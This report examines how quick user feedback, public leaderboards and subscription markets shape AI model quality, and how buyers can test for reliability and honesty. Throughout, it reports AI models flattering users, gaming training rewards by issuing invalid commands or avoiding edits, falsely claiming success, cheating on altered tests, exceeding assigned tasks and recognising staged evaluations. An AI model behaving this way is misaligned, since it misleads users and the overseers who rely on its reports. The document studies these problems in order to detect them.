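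The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI returned to a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. It is unclear from that count how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but a thumbs-up rating would not record such consequences.

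### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already tested its models for hallucination and deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress, not to block launches. After April, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early phase in which volunteers could try a model and comment on it. In training, it promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction, which a later section examines.

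The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goals he circulated included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality. That may suit people who want warmth and know what they are choosing, but the setting does not show them when a warm answer is wrong.

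### Models tuned for public votes

Public rankings give developers another reason to aim for quick approval. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement advertised the special version's Arena score of 1417 (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that score put it in second place, but the version people could download was different. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd (The Decoder, 2025).

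The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder noted that older models ranked above some widely used ones from Anthropic. Still, anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking relied on votes for a model they could not get.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena in the month before the launch, or 43 counting those on the separate image leaderboard. Developers could test several versions and release the one with the best score. The researchers, most of them at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, argued that this inflates scores.

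Luck is the first of two effects that contribute to the inflation. If a developer submits many identical copies of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and the best score will be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that a gap of this size is within the margin of error. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves in a simulation where private testing greatly raised the best score. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

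A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies will on average score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. That is enough to raise the expected share of wins against an equal rival from 50% to 52%.

The second effect is larger and does not disappear with more votes. If voters really prefer some versions to others, the developer can pick the one they like most. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, and it will keep that lead as new votes come in. In a second test by Singh and colleagues, two different versions of one model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

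In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called helping models to suit the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing". That is right for qualities that voters can judge. But when voters overlook errors, a developer who chooses the version they like best does nothing to reduce those errors, and may increase them if that version is also less careful.

Developers can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9% but was little better at other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so a model's Arena score might not rise as much. Still, the experiment shows that a developer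 can greatly improve a model's results on one kind of comparison without making it much better at other work.

Arena promised that if a developer had privately tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This corrects for luck, but developers can still choose the version that voters find most appealing.

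### Training on simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for approval makes models less honest. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval and compared each model before and after training. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news articles. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

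Another AI model checked the results for false claims. Across all the behaviours it checked, it agreed with human reviewers in 88 of 100 sample cases. The table shows the second method's results on 1,024 new items per task. A model no better than its untrained version would be chosen 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Choices won after training | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
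|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model was chosen more often and made more false claims, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. One sales model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Election statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies of the people.

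The paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The 188.6% increase it reports in social media disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

With 1,024 items per task, chance alone could explain most of the individual changes in the table. By a rough calculation, only the two social media changes are too large to be due to chance alone, and they go in opposite directions. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. On average, sales misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

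One result was also tested on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. False claims can explain little of this advantage, since they appeared in only about three more pitches per thousand. The model had mostly become more persuasive in other ways, and any extra false claims were a side effect.

The simulated audience saw only the text and could not look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognise a false claim and punish it. The experiment is closest to a very short trial in which nobody checks the answer. Its models also wrote advertisements and posts for others, so it is indirect evidence about assistants that compete for users.

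### Learning from accepted code

Cursor, the code editor discussed earlier, trains its models on what programmers do with their suggestions. One model, Tab, suggests the next change while the user types, and the user accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

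0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours a suggestion from Cursor's Tab model only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Quick feedback led the model to interrupt users less because the reward included a penalty for bothering them. But a suggestion with a hidden fault still counts as a success if the user accepts it.

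Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that can release a new version every five hours, trained on users' responses to the last one. In an A/B test, the trained version's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit remains is a better measure than whether the user initially accepts it, but faulty code can also remain because nobody has looked at it again.

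During training, Cursor initially discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a broken request to read a file. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so these failures never counted against it. The model later began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor then started counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward to stop the model from avoiding edits.

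Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who want to get work done will not put up with them. Their argument is convincing for failures that people notice. Both of Cursor's problems also left clear signs in its data, such as a falling rate of edits. If the model had instead learned to claim success falsely, and users had believed it, its scores would have risen and the data might have shown no such sign.

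Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit, which is too soon to reveal the kind of lasting complexity that He and colleagues found in projects that adopted Cursor. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

Developers do not have to follow users' verdicts. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better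 at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

Honesty and staying within a task are delayed traits, so a user might not have noticed problems with either in a short trial. OpenAI gave up a launch because of such problems, while it was releasing new models every few weeks. This is the best evidence that a developer's own tests can protect traits that quick verdicts miss. It also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a launch, though one case cannot show that the promise led to the decision.

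But the reported failures were serious enough to threaten the company as well as its users. An agent that acts without permission can cause public damage, and people would blame the developer. A model that is slightly too ready to say it has finished a job poses a much smaller risk to the company, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a launch for that. OpenAI also hasn't published whether users in A/B tests liked GPT-6.1 Astra, so it's unclear whether it had to overrule them.

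### How much of today's behaviour feedback explains

The GPT-4o episode and Cursor's experience show that training on quick feedback can produce behaviour that developers do not want. There is little evidence, however, on how much of current models' behaviour comes from such feedback. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models often take the user's side. The models could have learned this from ratings, from the text they were first trained on, or from examples of polite answers. Some developers may simply have wanted a friendly assistant.

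The same uncertainty applies to errors and false reports of success. A model may wrongly report that it has finished a task because people rewarded confident reports, because an automated test accepted unfinished work, or because it failed to detect its own mistake. Only the first cause would result from users' quick verdicts.

A developer could separate these causes by training the same model with and without user feedback, keeping everything else the same. It could then compare how often the two versions make serious errors, flatter users or hide failures. El and Zou's experiment has roughly this design, but with small models and simulated audiences. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a model it sells.

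## Do customers leave AI services that disappoint them later?

Developers would have less reason to build for first impressions if customers left once they discovered a model's faults. Monthly subscriptions make it easy to leave, and payment records show how many people cancel, but not why.

### How long subscribers stay

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which makes Grok. Nearly all of these customers had plans that cost $30 a month or less.

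Between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying after a year, depending on the developer. The approximate shares in the table come from Kitson (2026), *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, and the monthly losses are calculated from them.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI customers still paying | Average monthly loss since the previous row | Anthropic customers still paying | Average monthly loss since the previous row |
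|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | 23% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 months | 65% | 8% | 50% | 12% |
| 6 months | 55% | 5% | 40% | 7% |
| 12 months | 45% | 3% | 30% | 5% |

xAI lost customers at about the same pace as Anthropic during the first six months. Google did worst, with just over 20% left after a year.

In the same data, Netflix and Spotify keep roughly 70% of their customers for a year (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*). The median business software company keeps 91% of its revenue from one year to the next, but that figure counts revenue rather than customers (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). The four AI developers still do much better than the AI apps in RevenueCat's data, which keep about 6% of their monthly subscribers for a year.

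Card records leave out free use and accounts that employers pay for, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. They may also miss subscriptions bought through an app store, so someone who moves a subscription from a card to a phone account could look like a lost customer. The researchers used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to avoid counting people whose main card they couldn't see. This left 82 million consumers.

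Other records show customers staying longer. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* reports that ChatGPT kept 89% of its customers after one quarter and 74% after three. These figures may be higher because they cover a different period or count customers differently. In YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, 80.4% of nearly 41,000 Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not for Claude in December 2025 were still paying six months later. Many of them had presumably been subscribers for a long time already. About 3.6% left each month, close to OpenAI's monthly loss in the card data among customers in the second half of their first year. New subscribers are thus quite likely to leave within weeks, but those who stay for six months will probably stay for much longer.

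### Whether leaving punishes hidden faults

In the reputation models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro, the threat of losing customers keeps sellers honest. Easy cancellation should strengthen that threat. For example, a physiotherapist who learns that an AI service invented a reference in her leaflet can cancel her subscription before the next payment.

But people may also leave because a rival has released something new. A subscriber who switches to each new model after trying it for an evening never uses one long enough to learn how often it fails. The market then becomes a series of short trials, and easy cancellation helps whichever developer makes the next good impression.

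Even at current rates of customer loss, most of the income from a subscriber arrives after the first payment. If customers leave evenly between the dates in the table, a new OpenAI customer makes about 7.4 monthly payments in the first year, and a new Anthropic customer makes about 5.8. In the illustrative model of a seller's choices, later revenue worth 6.4 times the first payment gives a ratio of delayed to immediate quality of 0.88, where 1 is efficient. This ratio assumes customers eventually learn the full delayed quality, and it drops to 0.27 if they learn only 30% of it. Subscribers to the large services stay long enough to reward reliability, but how much they reward it depends heavily on whether they can recognise it.

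The retention figures don't show whether customers leave because of faults they discover later. If many did, one might expect the monthly loss to rise after several months, but it falls. The rate can fall even when some customers become disappointed later, because the least interested customers leave first. Suppose 30% of new customers have a 70% chance of leaving each month and the rest have a 3.5% chance. Then 77% of them would remain after one month, 64% after three, 57% after six and 46% after twelve. Those figures are within two percentage points of OpenAI's, although each customer's chance of leaving stays the same throughout the example.

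Payment dates could help tell these explanations apart. Suppose one group of customers subscribes in January and another in March, and a rival releases a model in June. If people leave for the new model, both groups shrink in June. If they leave because bad consequences take about four months to appear, the January group shrinks in May and the March group in July. The actual pattern would be less clear, because the consequences would reach different people at different times.

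A disappointed customer may also wait for a better alternative before leaving, in which case the new model affects only when they leave. To find out, researchers would have to ask people why they cancelled, or link cancellations to errors customers had found. They could also check which models people switched to. If those models usually make fewer errors in independent tests, the departures reward reliability, whatever reasons people give.

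### When a rival releases a new model

Egan and colleagues did find more switching around major releases. According to Kitson, when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of customers who pay that company after paying only its rival the month before rises by about 25%. The share is still 23% higher than usual the following month.

This appears to be a relative increase, so the absolute change is smaller than it may sound. If 4 in 100 of the rival's customers would start paying in an ordinary month, 5 in 100 do so in the month of a release. Four of those five would presumably have done so anyway, so releases seem to explain a minority of the switching even in the months when they happen. However, an ordinary month may include people who are still reacting to earlier releases. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Colander* that a leading model keeps its lead for only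 about 41 days.

The number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6 in February. Around the same time, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), OpenAI introduced advertisements and a cheaper subscription, Anthropic tightened its usage limits because demand had outgrown its computing capacity, and there was a campaign called QuitGPT. Any of these could have moved customers toward or away from Anthropic without anyone discovering an error.

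Free users may behave differently, because they can try a new assistant without giving up the old one. A study of worldwide app store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that major launches tended to coincide with growth for assistants as a whole. It found little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other.

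People who use two assistants side by side are better placed to notice that one is less reliable. Because ChatGPT is so much larger than its rivals, the share who do so can differ widely depending on whose users are counted. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* reports that between 31% and 48% of any other AI brand's customers also use OpenAI. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider. For example, if ChatGPT has 100 users, a rival has 20 and 8 people use both, those 8 make up 8% of ChatGPT's users and 40% of the rival's.

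According to YipitData, 27.5% of people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude dropped ChatGPT within six months, compared with 19.6% of those who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude. Some may have compared the two at length and kept the better one, while others may have already been unhappy with ChatGPT and bought Claude to replace it. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services is common, but less so now that each service can do more, so fewer subscribers make this kind of long comparison.

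The economic model that Egan and colleagues fitted to the payments implies that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%. Reputation can keep quality high only if the price includes a margin worth protecting, and strong price competition might leave too small a margin. A standard formula for a seller of one product sets the margin equal to the price divided by this sensitivity, which is 4.6 here (46% divided by 10%). A careful AI model that costs $15 a month to provide would sell for about $19.20, a margin of $4.20. That is enough in all but one of the cases worked out earlier from Shapiro's model. The exception is a market in which buyers take a year to notice a cut in quality and reputations also lose value quickly, where the developer would need more than $21.

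### Programmers who stay with a model

People who build software with AI can switch models even more easily than subscribers can. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models through one connection. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's public records from January to April 2025 to follow what happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released two Gemini models, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro.

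Use of each new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Programmers therefore seem to choose a model before they can know how easy its code is to maintain. In the study of projects that adopted Cursor, the early gain in output disappeared after about two months. Fradkin's records end 46 days after the release of Claude 3.7 and only 17 days after that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they cannot show whether people left months later.

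The records also suggest that not everyone rushes to the latest model. Claude 3.7 mostly took users from the previous Claude, while use of its rivals hardly changed. It stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more than twice as much per word of input and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was restricted at first, which held back its use. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had strengths that the benchmark didn't measure, or that its brand or its fit with particular coding tools kept people loyal. If it did have such strengths, the number of words processed can't show whether the market was rewarding a trait that users notice later, such as reliability, or one they notice immediately, such as a pleasant manner.

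*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger set of OpenRouter records, covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It found that some models' earliest users stayed far longer than people who arrived later. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in its launch month, May 2025, were still using it in the fourth month, according to a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*. Nearly all the users who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in the autumn of 2025 soon stopped using it.

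Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that the early users had a problem no previous model could solve. Once a new model solved it, they built their work around that model and had little reason to look for another. Later users had no such problem and were still comparing models.

If this is right, a good first impression doesn't keep users for long unless the model goes on doing the job. A company whose product depends on a model will hear from its own customers when the model fails, so its continued use is better evidence of reliability than a subscriber's. But the researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't check whether a model was the first to solve anyone's problem. The earliest users may have been more committed, and those who arrived in the autumn had newer models to choose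 from. Some users may also have stayed because rebuilding a working product is expensive.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) adds data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The leading models changed often. The ten most popular models of late 2025 had a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. No model led in every kind of work, and models differed in ways that benchmark scores didn't show. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores but consistently handled less than 30% of the text. Buyers evidently pay a lot for something that benchmarks don't measure. The reasons may include dependability, speed, support and habit.

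### What users complain about

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what disappoints people. It surveyed 388 people from technology forums and professional networks about seven AI services in late 2025. When asked what frustrated them most, 170 of them described something. The table shows the most common themes.

| Complaint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
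| Invented facts or references | 22.4% |
| Refusals and censored content | 15.3% |
| Forgetting earlier instructions | 10.0% |
| Usage limits | 8.8% |
| Slow responses | 8.2% |
| Ignoring instructions | 7.6% |
| Wordiness | 7.6% |
| Repetition | 5.9% |
| Poor reasoning | 4.7% |
| Agreeing instead of correcting | 2.9% |

Invented facts, usually called hallucinations, were the most common answer, so experienced users do notice and mind at least some faults that show up later. This is good evidence that such errors do developers some harm. But just over half of the answers concerned faults that users see during the exchange, such as refusals, slowness and wordiness. People can also complain only about faults they have recognised, so the low figure for undue agreement may mean either that it bothers few people or that few can tell when it happens.

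Complaints about invented facts were most common for ChatGPT and Gemini, complaints about refusals for ChatGPT and Claude, and complaints about undue agreement for Claude. Yet satisfaction with the leading services was almost the same, at 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. If customers believe that every model invents facts, an invented fact gives them little reason to leave any particular service. The survey did not link people's complaints to their decisions to switch.

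A person's first assistant may also have a lasting advantage. People who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who came to it from another service rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to habit and to the standards that a first experience sets. However, people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey, which would raise the average among those who stayed.

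These respondents are not typical users. Four in five used AI daily, and 82% of those who gave complete answers had used at least two services in the previous six months. Ordinary users probably notice fewer errors and have fewer alternatives in mind when they notice one.

### How companies choose

A company has an advantage over a household because it can combine the experience of many people. If 30 employees each do five tasks a day, a four-week pilot produces 3,000 tasks, or 1,500 for each of two models. That is enough to tell a 1% rate of serious errors from a 5% rate, which takes about 280 tasks per model, but not to tell 1% from 2%, which takes about 2,300. However, someone has to check the results, and checking 280 for each model at ten minutes apiece would take about 93 hours. A firm that only asks its staff whether they liked the tool learns little more about reliability than one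 employee would from a short trial.

Business usage records show that firms try several models but settle on one. Demirer and colleagues report that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most firms using several models still gave more than 90% of their use to a single one. Demirer and colleagues think this reflects experimentation more than a lasting division of work between models.

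A small firm sends too few requests to alternative models to test them well. If it makes 1,000 requests a month and gives 90% of them to its main model, it has 100 left for the alternatives. Those 100 could expose a very poor model but could not reliably distinguish a model that fails on 1% of tasks from one that fails on 5%. A firm that makes 100,000 requests a month would have enough, provided that it gave the alternatives similar work and recorded the failures.

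These records count the text that models process, so they do not show how a firm ran its pilot, whether it tested reliability or why it kept its model. Firms can run such tests, as Epoch AI did when it graded models on its own employees' tasks, but it is unclear how many buyers do anything similar before they sign a contract. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Anthropic's lead and rapid growth do not show whether those customers had found its models more reliable.

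Some developers depend more on business customers than others. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, according to Egan and colleagues. If businesses check reliability more carefully than consumers, Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason than OpenAI to make its models reliable. But AI companies generally don't train their models on business customers' data. Business customers' judgments can therefore affect a developer's revenue, but the feedback used to train its next model comes mostly from people who judge quickly.

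### Whether public bad news moves sales

Buyers who can't measure reliability themselves could rely on an independent tester. Suppose one published results showing that one AI model cheats on 1% of tasks and another on 5%, for instance by altering a test so that unfinished code passes. A user on a short trial could hardly discover this, because she would need to run hundreds of tasks with each model and recognise every case of cheating. But if the tester chose tasks that make cheating more likely, the rates in ordinary work could be far lower.

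The payment and usage studies contain no evidence that published results of this kind affect sales, though they mainly examined prices, new releases and general ability. The card records cover April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after wide public criticism. Researchers could use them to test whether OpenAI's customers then cancelled more often than its rivals' did, although a model that flattered people may have lost few customers.

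An experiment on OpenRouter, which already lists each model's price, speed and record of outages, would give a clearer answer. If the site also showed cheating rates to a randomly chosen half of its visitors, comparing the two groups' choices would show how much the information mattered. Programmers might respond more strongly than households, since an agent that cheats on a test can leave them with a broken program.

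In theory, when buyers learn about quality from bad news, a developer with a good reputation works hard to avoid scandal because it has a lot to lose. That requires buyers to connect the news with the developer. If a developer sells one careful model and one careless one, a buyer who judges by the brand will be wrong about at least one of them. Models also change quickly. By the time a bad result is widely known, the developer may have replaced the model and can say that the new version is better, which buyers cannot check until someone tests it.

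## What kind of trial would reveal reliability and honesty?

Buyers can plan their own trial to reveal a model's failures before they decide. The right plan depends on whether the errors they would otherwise miss are rare, slow to appear or hard for them to recognise.

### Pooling tasks and knowing where to look

A firm can test for rare errors by pooling its employees' tasks. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a model makes serious errors on fewer than 2% of tasks. By the formula for an error-free trial, it needs about 149 random tasks without a serious error, which ten employees can supply by doing 15 each. At ten minutes per task, checking takes about 25 hours. If employees choose the tasks, they may pick ones that suit the model or are easy to check, so taking every fifth job that comes in is safer.

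A firm that requires a trial with no failures will reject many good models. A model that fails on 1% of tasks would complete all 149 without a failure only 22% of the time. The firm could allow one failure, but it would need 236 tasks for the same confidence, and that model would still pass only 32% of the time. The firm should also decide beforehand how many failures to allow, because extending the trial after a bad result gives a poor model a second chance to pass.

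A firm can test fewer tasks if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose the model's errors all occur in one kind of task, such as reading tables in scanned contracts, which makes up a tenth of the work and which the model gets wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is still 2%, but testing 14 tasks of that kind gives the firm a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. If the firm has ten kinds of task and doesn't know which is risky, it has to test 14 of each, or 140 in total, which is nearly as many as the 149 it would need if it chose tasks at random. The people who do the work should therefore help plan the trial, since they may know which tasks are risky.

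### Tasks with known answers

Adding tasks to a trial doesn't help if nobody recognises the model's errors. A firm without the skill to judge the answers can test the model on old work whose right answer it has since learned, such as a contract in which a lawyer later found a flaw. Someone has to select and prepare these tasks, and the firm should keep them private so that developers cannot train on them.

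The firm should count wrong answers separately from cases where the model says it doesn't know. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5.1 is asked factual questions it must answer from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose one model gets 80 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 85 right and 15 wrong. The second scores higher if only right answers count, but the first is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

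Impossible tasks are an efficient test of honesty. In ordinary work, a user gets a false report of success only if the model fails and then hides the failure. If the model fails on 2% of ordinary tasks and hides a quarter of its failures, she needs 598 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of getting a false report, but only 11 impossible ones.

For *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues wrote 100 such tasks. Each gave the model a request and a record showing that a necessary step had failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The table shows how often six models claimed success anyway.

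| Model | No special instruction | Told to disclose failures | Told to use a four-part report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The four-part report had to include the status of the task, the evidence, any limitation and the next step. It added almost no overhead, and the share of useful answers rose from 75% to 99%.

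Claude Sonnet 5 looked like the least honest model without special instructions but the second most honest when told to disclose failures. A buyer should therefore test models with the instructions employees will use. Users' phrasing may matter too. Among the first three models tested, false claims were close to zero when the request was neutral and reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between set answers. The tasks also differed between the two kinds of request, so phrasing may not explain the whole difference.

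Because every task was impossible, a model that always reported failure would have got a perfect score. A buyer should also include tasks that the model can do.

Programmers can borrow a method from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered automated tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a program to report that 7 is not prime. A model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a human. The models are now old, but the method still works. *Under Pressure* (2026) contains four impossible tasks short enough for any programmer to copy. One asks for the exact sum of a list of any length in a fixed amount of time, without loops. An honest model explains that this is impossible, and hidden tests catch a model that has only stored the answers to the visible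 examples.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model may also recognise a staged task and behave differently from usual. Forkast describes a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which a model tried to work out what the researchers were measuring. It was completely wrong in about 70% of these cases, so its attempts to adapt often failed, but the test may still not have shown how it behaves in ordinary use. A real task from past work, with an attachment missing, looks less like a test than an invented puzzle does.

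### Blind comparison in the same format

A firm can reduce the influence of appearance by having a colleague remove the models' names and requiring both models to use the same template and write answers of similar length. The shared template matters because an answer's format can reveal which model wrote it, even without a name. Zhu and colleagues hid each model's instructions from the people marking the answers, but answers written as a four-part report were easy to recognise.

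Matching the format of the answers takes little effort, but it can remove a chart that helps the reader, and a tight word limit may exclude a necessary warning. The firm could have staff judge the content first and the presentation separately. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, and the French study of compar:IA votes found no sign that adjusting for style made the ranking a better measure of capability. Matching the format also doesn't help readers spot a false claim.

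### Rating the answer again

When the result of using a model becomes clear only later, a trial needs a second rating once users know that result. In the small BITE study, most revised ratings were less favourable, but there was no comparison group. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *RLHS*, which randomly assigned 200 people to one of two shopping assistants. Participants were shopping for a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the options only by asking the assistant. They rated the assistant after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again.

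The researchers had trained one assistant on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the assistants about the same at first, but their second ratings clearly differed between assistants. This strongly supports the remedy, although participants learned the outcome within minutes and spent none of their own money.

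A firm can use the same design by asking staff to rate each piece of work immediately and again on a set date, such as a month after a program goes into use. The trial must then last long enough for the slowest result it is meant to capture to appear. Staff should also record how similar work turns out without AI, since some projects would have gone wrong anyway.

### Pooled records and independent tests

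Several firms, or a developer, can pool records of failures, which helps with rare errors and lets people who can't spot an error benefit from those who can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a public example. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the company documented six recurring patterns of failure from 886 real sessions of internal use. These included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. A buyer can turn each pattern into a test task.

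A record of failures should also include the number of uses. Thirty reports of invented references in 100,000 uses is a tenth of the rate of three in 1,000. The record will still include only the failures that somebody recognised.

Developers also publish measurements of honesty. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same document that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement in a trait that takes time to notice, but the developer ran the test itself.

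Independent testers avoid that conflict of interest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. A buyer would need about 340 such tasks per model to tell 0.8% from 4.1% reliably, so the published result saves a lot of work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

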